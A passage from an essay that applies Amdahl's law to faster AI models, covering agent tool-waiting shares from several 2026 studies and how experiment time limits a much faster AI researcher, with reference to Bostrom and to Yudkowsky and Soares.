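The same formula applies when one model gets faster. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports a test by Cerebras, whose chips run the fast version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On GDPval, a set of tasks taken from professional work, the fast version finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard one, with no loss of quality. Cerebras ran both versions on July 31, 2026, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, with reasoning set to medium.

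Er doesn't compare the token speed with the standard service, so the factor of 14 comes from the announcement by OpenAI. With S = 5.6 and s = 14, the share of the original time that didn't get faster is

1 − p = (1/S − 1/s)/(1 − 1/s) = (0.179 − 0.071)/0.929 = 0.115

or about 12%. In a task that used to take an hour, the model wrote for 53 minutes and other things took 7. On the fast version, the writing takes a little under 4 minutes and the other things still take 7. They have gone from 12% of the time to 65%. Doubling the token speed again would raise the overall gain only from 5.6 to 6.8, and even instantaneous writing would raise it only to 8.7.

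The 12% unchanged share is an inference, and probably somewhat high. OpenAI says token speed rose by "up to" 14 times, and if the average gain was only ten times, the unchanged share was about 9%. The model might also have written different amounts in the two runs, which would change the times without any change in speed. And Cerebras sells the chips, chose the test and ran it. The figure is still a reasonable sign of how a large gain in one part becomes a smaller gain overall, since Cerebras has no reason to understate the overall gain.

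Er's other comparison can't be used in the same way. The fast version answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, a seventh of the time Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took. Cerebras says the fast version produces output 11 times faster. But these are different models that may write different amounts for each answer, so the gap between 7 and 11 is little evidence of how much time was spent outside the model.

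### Waiting for programs and people

Much of what language models now do involves agents, in which a model repeatedly calls other programs, such as a search engine or a code tester, reads the results and decides what to do next. The model usually can't write its next step until the program has finished. *SPORK* (2026) reports how much time agents spend waiting for programs during three sets of tasks, and *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports this for programming tasks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten applications and found that in five of them, the programs and their surroundings took the most time or about as much as the model.

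The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares, assuming that the model becomes 14 times faster and everything else takes as long as before.

| Task | Time outside the model | Speedup with a model 14 times faster | Limit with an instant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (inferred from Er) | 12% | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Business database requests (*SPORK*) | 16% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| General questions using web search (*SPORK*) | 19% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
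| Fixing software bugs (*TomasuLLM*) | 35% | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Searching and browsing web pages (*SPORK*) | 37% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Working in a command-line terminal (*TomasuLLM*) | 40% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Operating a desktop computer (Chang and colleagues) | over 70% | under 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| Automated machine-learning research (Chang and colleagues) | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The shares come from different models and machines, and they depend on how slow the model was. The database programs in *SPORK* also had an artificial delay of at least two seconds. Still, the last row matters for predictions about fast AI researchers. In that application, running experiments takes most of the time, so making the model 10,000 times faster would save at most a tenth of the total.

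These shares aren't fixed. *TomasuLLM* describes a system that guesses which program the model will call next and starts it early. Somewhat under half of its guesses are usable, and with it agents fix bugs 1.31 times faster and complete terminal tasks 1.35 times faster. If the programs took no time, those figures would be 1.54 and 1.67, so the system achieves a good part of the possible gain. Other delays come from repeated work. In one search application that Chang and colleagues studied, 27% of the distinct queries accounted for 67% of the calls to the search engine, and storing the results of earlier searches cut total search time by 19%.

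People cause longer waits than programs do. Chang and colleagues found that sessions in real use often sit idle for minutes or hours between steps. A faster model can indirectly shorten some of these waits. OpenAI says its researchers commonly started a batch of experiments in the evening and checked the results in the morning, but can go through several rounds in a working day with the fast model. The model's speed changed how they organized their time, an effect Amdahl's law leaves out because it assumes that each part of the work takes a fixed share of the original time.

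### Waiting for experiments

A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience a one-day laboratory test as a 27-year wait. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might partly escape the slowness of the outside world by acting through very small bodies or living in a virtual world, but neither would make a cell culture grow faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is a real limit. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their supplement, compares it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, not 18, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

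They argue that the limit is weaker than it looks, because thought can replace some experiments and shorten others. A faster thinker might find the answer in existing data or design a quicker test. It could run many rough tests at once instead of a single slow, careful one. Averaging those tests, like pooling neurons, would remove only the errors they don't share. It could also test many things in one complicated experiment and spend its extra time separating the effects, or build a device that works whichever of its guesses is true.

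To see what these methods could achieve, let f be the share of a project spent on tests, let g be the factor by which better planning shortens them, and let s be the speedup of thought. Then

S = 1/(f/g + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose tests take half of a project's time and thought becomes 10,000 times faster. If the tests run no faster, the project finishes about twice as fast. If they run 10 times faster, it finishes about 20 times as fast, and if they run 100 times faster, about 198 times. In each case the project's speedup is close to g/f, where g is the speedup of the tests and f is the share of the time they originally took, so it depends almost entirely on the tests. Making thought a million times faster instead of 10,000 would add almost nothing.

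The disagreement is therefore mostly about g, and historical examples don't settle it. The supplement mentions the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15, a speedup of only 1.15. More impressively, researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment, which suggests that g can become large once people have worked on a bottleneck for long enough. But that work took years and involved building and testing machines.

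The supplement's other main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Eight years passed before astronomers tested Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody needed to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The example shows that a good thinker can learn a lot from old data. But astronomers had spent decades collecting those data, and although general relativity turned out to be right, many theories that fit the existing evidence turn out to be wrong.

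The chip engineer believed that million-fold speedups were physically possible, but he expected the physical world to limit research and development at much lower speedups. A camera, for example, has to collect enough light for each picture, so a robot's brain can't use a new image every few nanoseconds.

Faster thought would help most in mathematics and some kinds of programming, where f is small because they need few outside tests. Drug trials are at the other end, because observing a patient's response over five years takes five years, although a better early sign of success could shorten the wait. There are few careful estimates for most technologies in between. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says almost nobody is working on them. It proposes choosing a particular technology, making explicit assumptions about the number of AI workers, their speed and the physical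 equipment they can use, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it.
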